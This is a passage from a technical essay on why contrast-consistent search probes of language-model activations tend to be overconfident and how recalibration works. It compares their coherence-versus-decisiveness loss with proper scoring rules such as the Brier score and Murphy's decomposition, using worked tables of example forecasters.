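| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.74 and 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.89 and 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.96 and 0.04 |

The value 0.89 results from the choice of λ and does not measure the probability that the answer is correct. The probe would output 0.89 whether it was right 60% or 99% of the time.

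Pairs whose two texts fall on the same side of 0 also limit the growth. If both texts lie at 1, a longer θ pushes both outputs towards 1 and their sum towards 2, which raises the consistency loss. Suppose a share q of the pairs have both texts at 1 or both at −1, and the rest have one at each. With the symmetric confidence loss and no weight decay, the best output for a text on the positive side is

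(1 + 2q)/(1 + 4q)

| Share of same-side pairs | Best output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.75 |

Only incoherence triggers this restraint. A probe that separates every pair but chooses the wrong answer 30% of the time has no same-side pairs, so its best outputs are still 0 and 1, and its confident wrong answers do not slow the growth.

### Supervised probes pay for errors

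Supervised probes usually train on the logistic loss, the −ln of the probability given to the correct label. An output of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 if the statement is true and 4.6 if it is false. For the pair at s and −s, with the right answer chosen 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.61 at s = 1, 0.73 at s = 2 and 1.51 at s = 5. It is lowest at s = 0.85, where the outputs are 0.7 and 0.3. Training on labels therefore stops s from growing past the point where the probe is calibrated.

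This works only if the probe cannot avoid making errors on the training set. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate the true and false training statements perfectly, and a longer θ then always lowers the logistic loss too. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, explain that the weights then grow without limit and the outputs approach 0 and 1. According to *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), the calibration of such classifiers gets worse as one class becomes rarer.

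Bai and colleagues also proved that logistic regression is somewhat overconfident when examples far outnumber dimensions and the model has the correct form. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularization. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so it shrinks toward zero as examples are added. More data would not remove the incentive to be confident in CCS, because the confidence loss has the same minimum however many pairs there are.

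Recent measurements of supervised probes' calibration vary widely. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts outputs into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and averages the gap between the mean output and the actual frequency in each bin. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict whether a language model's forecasts would prove correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words. The probe and the stated confidence each ranked a correct forecast above an incorrect one about 76% of the time. On questions from two other news sources, the probe's error rose to 0.064 and 0.140, still lower than the stated confidence's error on the same questions.

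In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found much worse calibration in supervised probes that judged answers to medical questions. Using four language models, they trained the probes on textbook-style wording and tested them on that style and three others, including clinical notes and casual messages. The mean calibration error was 0.341 overall and 0.231 on the textbook style. The training set had 800 texts, few enough for a linear probe to separate perfectly in activations with 2,304 to 4,096 entries.

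A more flexible probe can be worse calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks, using 600 training examples per subject. The neural networks had substantially higher calibration errors, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

Clean training data can also make a probe too confident. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends flights based on a traveller's past choices. They trained probes to reproduce the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the traveller's preferences. These targets already expressed uncertainty, and the traveller always chose according to those preferences.

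Tsvilodub and colleagues then replaced one or three of the choices with random ones. The ideal reasoner became less certain, but the probes stayed too confident. Their divergence from the ideal probabilities was 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three. Raising the probes' probabilities to a power of about 0.2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 reduced the divergence to 0.083 and 0.059. With two options, this adjustment would turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.61 and 0.39. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the noise-free training data caused the overconfidence, but did not test this by training on noisy data.

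### CCS probes on new questions

Roger trained CCS probes on activations from UnifiedQA and GPT-J and calculated their loss on new questions. Some had losses above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. They often gave high outputs to both "Yes" and "No", or low outputs to both. Roger concluded that the probes were often very overconfident and had badly overfitted the training data.

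Same-side pairs may account for the overconfidence. When there are more dimensions than training activations, θ can separate nearly every training pair, partly by using accidental differences between the texts. Few same-side pairs are then left to limit θ's length, so it grows long. A new question lacks those accidental differences, so both of its texts may fall on the same side, and the long θ then makes both outputs confident. This would explain why even weak weight decay helped. Without it, Roger found much higher test losses and somewhat lower accuracy.

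Despite these losses, the probes still answered most questions correctly. If the correct answer is yes, outputs of 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No" are badly incoherent, with a CCS loss of 1.60. But the probe averages 0.99 with 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, which gives 0.545, so it still answers yes. If one pair in eight had these outputs and the other seven had no loss, the average loss would be 0.2 even with every answer correct.

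Roger also found many averages close to 0.5 on new questions, because two high outputs or two low ones largely cancel out. An average near 0.5 can come from two very confident outputs that contradict each other, so a histogram of the averages alone would make such a probe look suitably cautious.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy for the two UnifiedQA probes that Fry and colleagues trained on BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions about short passages. The confident encoder probe was 52% accurate, while the decoder probe, with outputs near 0.5, was 98% accurate.

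The encoder's activations did contain useful information. On the same questions, a supervised probe was 89% accurate and the first principal component of the differences was 78% accurate. Even random directions averaged 60%, partly because each probe's accuracy is the higher of its two possible scores. CCS had found a direction that allowed confident outputs but was almost useless for answering the questions.

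The decoder probe was underconfident, so the confidence term does not make every probe overconfident. The term rewards outputs near 0 and 1, but how confident a probe becomes also depends on the activations and on when training stops. In both cases, someone who read the outputs as probabilities would have trusted the wrong probe.

In *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project, Tao, McCann and Calero Forero trained CCS probes with and without the confidence term on DeBERTa, another of the models in the original study. Most predictions were close to 0 or 1 with the term and clustered around 0.5 without it. They also weakened the term by raising the smaller output to the sixth power instead of squaring it, and the predictions fell between these two patterns.

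### Does overconfidence matter if the answers are right?

Overconfidence is harmless if a researcher only wants yes-or-no answers. CCS answers yes if p(x+) is greater than p(x−). As Fry and colleagues point out, the sigmoid always increases, so this is the same as

θ·[φ(x+) − φ(x−)] > 0

The bias b cancels out, and multiplying θ by a positive number cannot change the sign, so Schouten and Bloem could fix the length of θ at 1 without losing accuracy.

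Overconfident outputs can also rank statements correctly. A longer θ moves 0.6 and 0.7 closer to 1 but keeps them in the same order. The averaged outputs that CCS uses for questions are less reliable in this respect. Suppose the texts of one question lie at 3 and 1, and those of another at 0.8 and −0.8:

| Length of θ | Average for the first question | Average for the second question |
|---|---|---|
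| One tenth | 0.525 | 0.520 |
| Original | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The probe answers yes to both questions whether θ is short or long, but the length of θ changes which answer is more confident. When θ is short, the average mostly reflects the distance between the two texts. When θ is longer, the sigmoid flattens the difference between 3 and 1, so the incoherent pair gets the less confident answer.

The scale of the outputs matters most when someone has to act on them, for example by sending every answer scored below 0.8 to a human reviewer. Mishra and colleagues found that the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers for Llama-3-8B was 0.64 for textbook wording, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual messages. The probe still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than not in all four styles, but a cutoff chosen for one style would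 have worked badly on another.

Comparing different types of probes also requires a common scale. *Truth-value judgment in language models* measures how much a probe's output changes when the text before a statement changes. It first rescales the probes so that their outputs have the same variance on statements without preceding text. This needs no labels, but it does not make the outputs match how often the statements are true.

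### What recalibration can repair

With some labelled examples, one can adjust a trained probe's outputs without changing θ's direction. Temperature scaling divides the input to the sigmoid by a single number, which corrects for weights that have grown too large. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, so it can also shift the outputs up or down. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps, which is more flexible but needs more data.

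Tao and colleagues tried two of these methods on CCS. They measured the results with the Brier score, for which a constant output of 0.5 gets 0.25 and lower is better:

| Method | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier score | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 86% | 0.107 | 66% | 0.259 |
| CCS with Platt scaling | 87% | 0.089 | 69% | 0.198 |
| CCS with isotonic regression | 72% | 0.155 | 66% | 0.225 |
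| Supervised probe | 93% | 0.055 | 80% | 0.139 |

On BoolQ, the original CCS probabilities scored slightly worse than a constant 0.5, although the probe chose the right answer 66% of the time. Giving every chosen answer a probability of 0.66 would have scored about 0.225. Platt scaling did better than that, so the CCS outputs did contain some information about which answers were more likely to be right, but their original scale obscured it.

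Tao and colleagues also tried to improve calibration without labels by replacing the confidence loss with a penalty on outputs that vary when training randomly switches off parts of the input. This lowered the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.095 on IMDB but left it unchanged at 0.260 on BoolQ.

Mishra and colleagues got similar results when they recalibrated their supervised probes. Platt scaling reduced the mean calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style still had errors above 0.05, a common standard for good calibration.

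Recalibration does not make a probe more informative. For one question about statistics, a probe in the medical study assigned 1.000 to the wrong answer and 0.003 to the right one. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still favor the wrong answer. A probe that has found a useless direction might be right only 52% of the time, however confident it is. Correct recalibration would move all its outputs to about 0.52 or 0.48, making it well calibrated but almost indistinguishable from the trivial probe.

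An adjustment fitted on one dataset may also fail on another. When Tao and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on BoolQ and applied it to IMDB, the Brier score rose from 0.113 to 0.192 and accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. Fitting it on IMDB and applying it to BoolQ made almost no difference. This is a serious limitation for CCS, because the questions that have labels may differ from the unsettled ones that motivated training without labels.

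Labels can cause overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) analyses the case where annotators disagree but the training data records only the majority vote. If 70% of annotators judge each statement in a group true, every statement is labelled "true", and temperature scaling moves the outputs for those statements towards 1 instead of 0.7. Fitting the temperature to the full distribution of votes would avoid this.

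Even with perfect labels, recalibration matches the probe's outputs to how often statements are true, not to how strongly the language model believes them. Suppose a model is certain of all its answers and always right, but a noisy probe misreads 30% of them. Recalibration will give the probe's answers a probability of 0.7, which accurately estimates how often the probe is right but doesn't show that the model was certain.

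## How do proper scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness?

Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can still state well-calibrated probabilities, much as a trivial probe can still be coherent. Meteorologists and statisticians therefore compare forecasts with what happened, using scores that reward both calibration and information.

### The Brier score

While working at the US Weather Bureau, Brier proposed the best known of these scores in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Under the scoring systems of the time, forecasters could sometimes score better by stating something other than what they expected. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

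The modern Brier score for yes–no events, used above for stock forecasts and CCS probes, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

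Brier illustrated the score with ten forecasts of rain, which fell three times. In modern units, the forecaster scored about 0.095. Someone who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, and saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.22.

### Why the Brier score is proper

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

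The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p. The loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other part, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. Here are the expected losses when q is 0.7:

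| Stated p | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Claiming certainty scores worse here than saying 0.5. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the score with unjustified zeros and ones would be "fooling nobody but himself".

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. The linear score is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If q is 0.7, the expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns that this score encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the most likely outcomes.

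The share of wrong answers is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out that this score depends only on whether each probability is on the correct side of ½. A forecaster who believes 0.7 therefore expects the same score whether they report 0.7 or 0.99.

### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). We can derive them from the proof above.

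Take all the questions to which a forecaster gives the same probability p, and let q now be the share of them that turn out to be true. By the same algebra, the mean loss for this group is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Let b be the base rate, the share of all the questions that are true. The values of q average to b when each group counts in proportion to its size, so

mean of q(1 − q) = b(1 − b) − mean of (q − b)²

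Adding the mean of (p − q)² gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the mean of (p − q)², the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so 0 is best.
- Resolution is the mean of (q − b)², which is large if the questions given high probabilities are true much more often than those given low ones. Higher is better.
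- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends only on the questions, and is highest when half of them are true.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each part is also a Brier score or a difference between two. Suppose we recalibrate the forecasts by replacing each p with q, the actual frequency for its group. Reliability is how much this improves the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate, and uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate.

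### Four forecasters

Suppose four people assign probabilities to the same 100 statements, of which 50 are true.

- A says 0.5 every time.
- B says 0.8 for 50 statements, of which 40 are true, and 0.2 for the other 50, of which 10 are true.
- C sorts the statements exactly as B does, but says 1 instead of 0.8 and 0 instead of 0.2.
- D says 1 for 50 statements chosen at random and 0 for the rest. In each group, 25 are true.

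| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

B's resolution is 0.09 because the frequencies in the two groups, 0.8 and 0.2, are each 0.3 away from the base rate of 0.5. C has the same resolution but loses 0.04 for overconfidence, since both of C's forecasts are 0.2 away from the actual frequencies.

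C and D both sound certain, but C's forecasts are much easier to repair. Statistical correction replaces C's forecasts of 1 with 0.8 and its forecasts of 0 with 0.2, which gives B's forecasts. It replaces all of D's forecasts with 0.5, which gives A's. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

Resolution also does not depend on whether high probabilities go to the true statements or the false ones. A forecaster who said 0.2 whenever B said 0.8, and 0.8 whenever B said 0.2, would have the same resolution as B, 0.09, but a reliability term of 0.36 and a Brier score of 0.52, slightly worse than D's. Recalibration would turn these forecasts into B's as well.

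### The base-rate forecaster

A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts do not help tell true statements from false ones. The same strategy achieves calibration for any base rate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be calibrated by saying 30% every day.

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call this forecaster well calibrated but clearly useless to anyone who already knows the base rate. Foster and Hart (2022) object more generally to using calibration to test expertise, because forecasters can always make their calibration error arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score instead.

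Under the Brier score, the base rate b is the best forecast for someone with no other information, because a constant forecast c scores (c − b)² + b(1 − b), which is lowest when c = b. But any calibrated forecaster who can separate likelier events from less likely ones gets a lower score.

What counts as a good Brier score depends on the base rate. Always saying 0.5 when half the statements are true scores 0.25, while always saying 0.01 about an event that happens 1% of the time scores 0.0099, though neither forecaster can tell one case from another. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise comparing raw scores only for forecasts of the same events.

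Meteorologists often report a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference such as the base rate. For the Brier score, it is

1 − (forecaster's score)/(reference score)

A gets a skill score of 0, B gets 0.36, C gets 0.20 and D gets −1. But Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, even when the score they are based on is proper. For the Brier skill score, the benefit a forecaster gets from misstating their beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

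### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes judging forecasts by the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. A sharp forecast gives a narrow range for a quantity such as temperature, or a probability near 0 or 1 for a yes–no question.

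Of the four forecasters, A and B are calibrated, and B is sharper than A, so the principle selects B. Without the calibration condition, it would favour C and D equally, although D is guessing.

Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated the need for sharpness with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. They compared four forecasters:

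- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the overall distribution of outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution with one shifted up or down by 1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, which they took from an earlier paper by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chooses at random between three faulty forecasts. One is too high, one is too low and one is too wide.

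The usual calibration check tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the ranges that a forecaster considers equally likely. All four forecasters passed. The table shows how often outcomes fell within each forecaster's central 90% prediction range, and the average width of that range.

| Forecaster | Outcomes within the 90% range | Mean width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
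| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The last column gives the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for numerical forecasts. It applies the Brier score to the event "the outcome is at most t" and integrates the result over every threshold t. Lower scores are better, and here the forecasters rank in the same order by score as by the width of their ranges.

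The same approach worked on 5,136 real forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. A method that used readings from nearby weather stations produced 90% ranges that were 5.31 metres per second wide on average and contained 88.4% of outcomes. The ranges from a standard time-series model averaged 6.55 metres per second and contained 90.4%. The first method also had the better (lower) score, 0.97 against 1.12.

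However, a proper score can rank an uncalibrated forecaster above a calibrated one. A is calibrated and C is not, but C has the better Brier score because its gain in resolution, 0.09, outweighs its reliability penalty of 0.04. C's advantage depends on how well it sorts the statements. A forecaster who only says 0 or 1 has a Brier score equal to their error rate, so they beat A only if they are right more than 75% of the time.

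Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to making ideal forecasts. They stated this loosely because they found that forecasts can pass some weaker calibration tests and still be sharper than the ideal ones.

For yes–no questions, the kind of calibration used here is strict enough to prevent this. Suppose half of the 50 statements B puts at 0.8 have a 0.9 chance of being true, and the other half have a 0.7 chance. B's forecast is the average of the two. Averaging brings forecasts closer together, so B cannot be sharper than someone who tells the two kinds of statement apart.

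*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a formula for how much missing such distinctions adds to a score. If B's statements at 0.2 are likewise a mixture of 0.1 and 0.3, B's score of 0.16 consists of 0 for miscalibration, 0.01 for lost information and 0.15 for the uncertainty that would remain with that information. C's score of 0.20 has the same last two parts, plus 0.04 for miscalibration.

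### Sharpness and resolution

Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so we can calculate it before knowing any outcomes, while resolution also depends on the outcomes. To compare them, we can measure sharpness as the mean of (p − b)², the squared distance of the forecasts from the base rate. Resolution has the same formula with the actual frequency q in place of p.

If a forecaster is calibrated, p equals q in every group, so the two are equal. They can differ if the forecaster is not calibrated:

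| Forecaster | Sharpness | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B: 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B's groups, but stating 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C: B's groups, but stating 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| D: 1 or 0 at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

C's sharpness is greater than its resolution because C is overconfident, while the underconfident forecaster in the third row has less sharpness than resolution. Both forecasters' probabilities are 0.2 away from the actual frequencies, so they have the same Brier score.

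A forecaster can have equal sharpness and resolution and still be miscalibrated. For example, someone who swaps B's forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 has a sharpness and resolution of 0.09 each but is badly miscalibrated.

Some authors use "sharpness" differently. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that it is another name for the resolution term. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses it for uncertainty minus resolution, so lower values are better. This difference is 0.25 for A and D and 0.16 for B and C.

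Resolution is also harder to measure than the examples suggest. If a forecaster gives a different probability to each of 100 statements, each group contains only one statement, so its actual frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty, even if the forecaster was guessing.

The usual solution is to sort the forecasts into bins, as for expected calibration error. But Siegert explains that if forecasts vary within a bin, the three parts may no longer add up to the Brier score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* offers a newer decomposition that is always exact.

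### Refinement and other proper scores

DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters without choosing a scoring rule. They call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if we could imitate B using only A's forecasts and a random device.

For example, we could imitate B using the forecasts of someone who is always right. When that person says 1, we say 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. When they say 0, we say 0.8 with probability 0.2 and 0.2 with probability 0.8. Our forecasts would then be calibrated and have the same distribution as B's. We could also imitate A using B's forecasts, by ignoring them and always saying 0.5. We could not imitate B using A's forecasts, because A always says 0.5.

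DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score favours the more refined of two calibrated forecasters. They also showed that any such score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Bröcker extended the decomposition to events with more than two possible outcomes.

However, sometimes neither of two forecasters is more refined than the other. Suppose a fifth person, E, knows the answers for 30 of the 100 statements, 15 true and 15 false. E says 1 or 0 for these and 0.5 for the other 70, and is calibrated. We could not imitate E using B's forecasts, because B is never certain. We could not imitate B using E's forecasts either, because they separate too few of the true statements from the false ones.

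The scoring rule determines which of them scores better. The logarithmic score is the negative natural log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, and it has the same formula as the logistic loss used to train supervised probes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.20 | Infinite |
| E | 0.175 | 0.485 |

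B does better on the Brier score and E on the logarithmic score. The two scores also rank A and C differently, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can still rank forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on what the forecasts are for.

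## Is coherence against decisiveness the same trade-off?

CCS combines a coherence test with a reward for decisive outputs, much as forecasters combine calibration with sharpness. To compare the two approaches, we can treat the four forecasters A, B, C and D as probes. Each assigns its usual probability to a statement and the remaining probability to the negation, so all four are perfectly coherent. Their consistency loss is zero, which leaves only the confidence loss, the square of the smaller output:

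| Forecaster | Outputs for each pair | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B: calibrated, right 80% of the time | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.04 |
| C: B's answers, stated with certainty | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| D: random answers, stated with certainty | 1 and 0 | 0 |

D's answers are guesses, but it has the same perfect loss as C and a better loss than B. B has the best Brier score, at 0.16, and D has the worst, at 0.50. If these were four runs of CCS, choosing the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, could not distinguish C from D.

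The CCS loss also penalises honest ignorance. The fifth forecaster, E, knew whether 30 of the 100 statements were true and said 0.5 for the rest. E's loss is 0.175, much higher than D's.

### Where the parallel holds

An uninformative answer can satisfy both calibration and coherence. Someone who always states the base rate is calibrated, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies negation consistency. Both calibration and coherence therefore need a second criterion that favours decisive answers.

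On contrast pairs, the trivial probe even passes both tests, because exactly one text in each pair is true.

Decisiveness also resembles sharpness. Both depend only on the forecasts, so a guesser can have as much of either as they like.

The difference is in how much the first criterion limits the second. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, and calibration stops forecasters from being more confident than their information allows. Coherence sets no such limit, because 1 and 0 always sum to 1. Here are the most extreme probabilities each criterion allows when half the statements are true and the forecaster is equally sure of every answer:

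| What the forecaster knows | Limit set by calibration | Limit set by coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Enough to be right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 1 |
| Every answer | 1 | 1 |

Calibration and sharpness therefore conflict for anyone who doesn't know everything, but even someone who is guessing can be both perfectly coherent and perfectly decisive. A linear probe may still have to give up some coherence for decisiveness, or the reverse, because it may not be able to separate the two texts in every pair. That limit comes from how the activations are arranged, not from the probe's errors.

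### What coherence can reveal about calibration

Checking coherence requires only the probabilities, not the outcomes needed to check calibration, so Andrews and Sarkar could apply their betting test to events that had not happened yet. *JevBench* (2026), a test of whether models like Jev answer related questions consistently, gives frequent errors in answer keys as another reason not to rely on them.

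Incoherence sometimes proves miscalibration even when the correct labels are unknown. Jev's probabilities for three labels summed to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label was correct each time, so the labels' actual frequencies must sum to 1, and Jev's average probabilities were too high by a total of at least 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that coherence and calibration overlap but are not the same.

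Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, worked out how far they overlap. If the answers to each question are calibrated, then the average answers must be coherent, because they equal the actual frequencies, and frequencies obey the laws of probability. Individual answers need not be coherent. Kato's examples use a model that gives these probabilities to a statement A and its negation:

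| A | Not A | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Suppose only the first two pairs occur, equally often, and A is true exactly when the model gives it probability 1. Then the answers about A are always right, while "not A" always gets 0.5 and is true half the time. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but neither pair sums to 1, and the consistency loss is 0.25 for each.

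If all four pairs occur equally often, both columns average 0.5, so the averages are coherent, but the model must still be miscalibrated. If its answers about A are calibrated, A is false whenever the model gives it 0 and true whenever the model gives it 1. "Not A" is then always true when the model gives it 0.75 and always false when the model gives it 0.25. Each of those answers is off by 0.25, so the average error over both questions is 0.0625. Kato proved that no other pattern of true and false answers gives a smaller average error.

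The average distance from these pairs to the nearest coherent pair is 0.1875 by Kato's measure, three times the provable calibration error. An auditor who reported the amount of incoherence as the amount of miscalibration would therefore overstate the evidence.

Kato applied the method to four models, including Jev, on two public datasets. One of the eight model-dataset combinations failed a preliminary test. For the other seven, the method gave lower bounds on calibration error between 0.029 and 0.194 without using any labels.

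A minimum of zero would not show that a model was calibrated. D is always coherent, so the method would find nothing wrong, although D's probabilities are 0.5 away from the actual frequencies. The same applies to a probe trained on the consistency loss, because better training leaves less incoherence by which to detect the probe's miscalibration.

### Sharpness without resolution

For a coherent pair of outputs p and 1 − p, the CCS loss is

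(0.5 − |p − 0.5|)²

The confidence penalty depends only on how far p is from 0.5, so the loss rewards sharpness whether or not the statements with high probabilities are true more often than the others.

For example, suppose we shuffle B's forecasts at random among the 100 statements. The CCS loss stays at 0.04, because the numbers of 0.8 and 0.2 forecasts haven't changed. But about half the statements in each group are now true, so the resolution falls from 0.09 to about 0 and the Brier score rises from 0.16 to about 0.34.

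If a forecaster is calibrated, its sharpness equals its resolution, so rewarding one rewards the other. Gneiting and colleagues can reasonably use sharpness as a second criterion because they apply it only to calibrated forecasts. CCS applies it to coherent forecasts, whose sharpness and resolution can differ as much as they do for D.

### Who sets the exchange rate?

In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, 0.01 of extra resolution offsets 0.01 of extra miscalibration. This one-to-one trade-off follows from the algebra of squared errors. The logarithmic score weights the two differently, so choosing a proper score involves some judgement. But under any strictly proper score, forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

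Adding a separate reward for sharpness removes this guarantee. Suppose the true chance of an event is q, and we subtract w(p − ½)² from the forecaster's Brier score. Leaving out q(1 − q), which the forecaster cannot affect, the expected loss is

(p − q)² − w(p − ½)²

If w is less than 1, this is lowest when

p − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − w)

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The reward multiplies the honest distance from 0.5 by 1/(1 − w):

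| Weight w | Best p when q = 0.6 | Best p when q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Even with correct labels, a decisiveness reward causes overconfidence, but a small weight on that reward causes only a small exaggeration because the Brier score still penalises errors. CCS has no term that penalises errors, so any positive weight on the confidence loss makes 1 and 0 the best outputs.

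The weight does affect how CCS ranks less extreme outputs. With equal weights, the incoherent pair 0.8 and 0.1, which sums to 0.9, has a lower loss than the coherent pair 0.85 and 0.15 (0.02 against 0.0225). If the weight on the confidence loss is below 0.8, the coherent pair has the lower loss.

We can't determine the right weight from the questions themselves. The form of the penalty is also a choice, and Scoville and colleagues make its exponent an adjustable setting. Researchers could choose these settings by testing probes on labelled questions, but the probes would then depend on labels.

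### A probe that marks its own work

The theory of proper scores explains why rewarding confidence seems reasonable and what it leaves out. For any proper score, Waghmare and Ziegel split the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the truth + divergence of the forecast from the truth

Entropy is the loss that remains when the stated chance p equals the true chance q, and divergence is the additional loss when p differs from q. For the Brier score, entropy is q(1 − q) and divergence is (p − q)², the two terms in the proof that the score is proper. For the logarithmic score, they are Shannon entropy and KL divergence.

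Without labels, we don't know q and cannot calculate either part. One substitute is the loss that the probe itself would expect if its own output p were the true chance. The divergence is then zero, because the probe's opinion matches itself, and the whole expected loss is the probe's own entropy, p(1 − p). Here are both calculations when the true chance is 0.8:

| Stated p | Entropy of the truth | Divergence | Actual expected loss | Loss the probe would expect |
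|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 |

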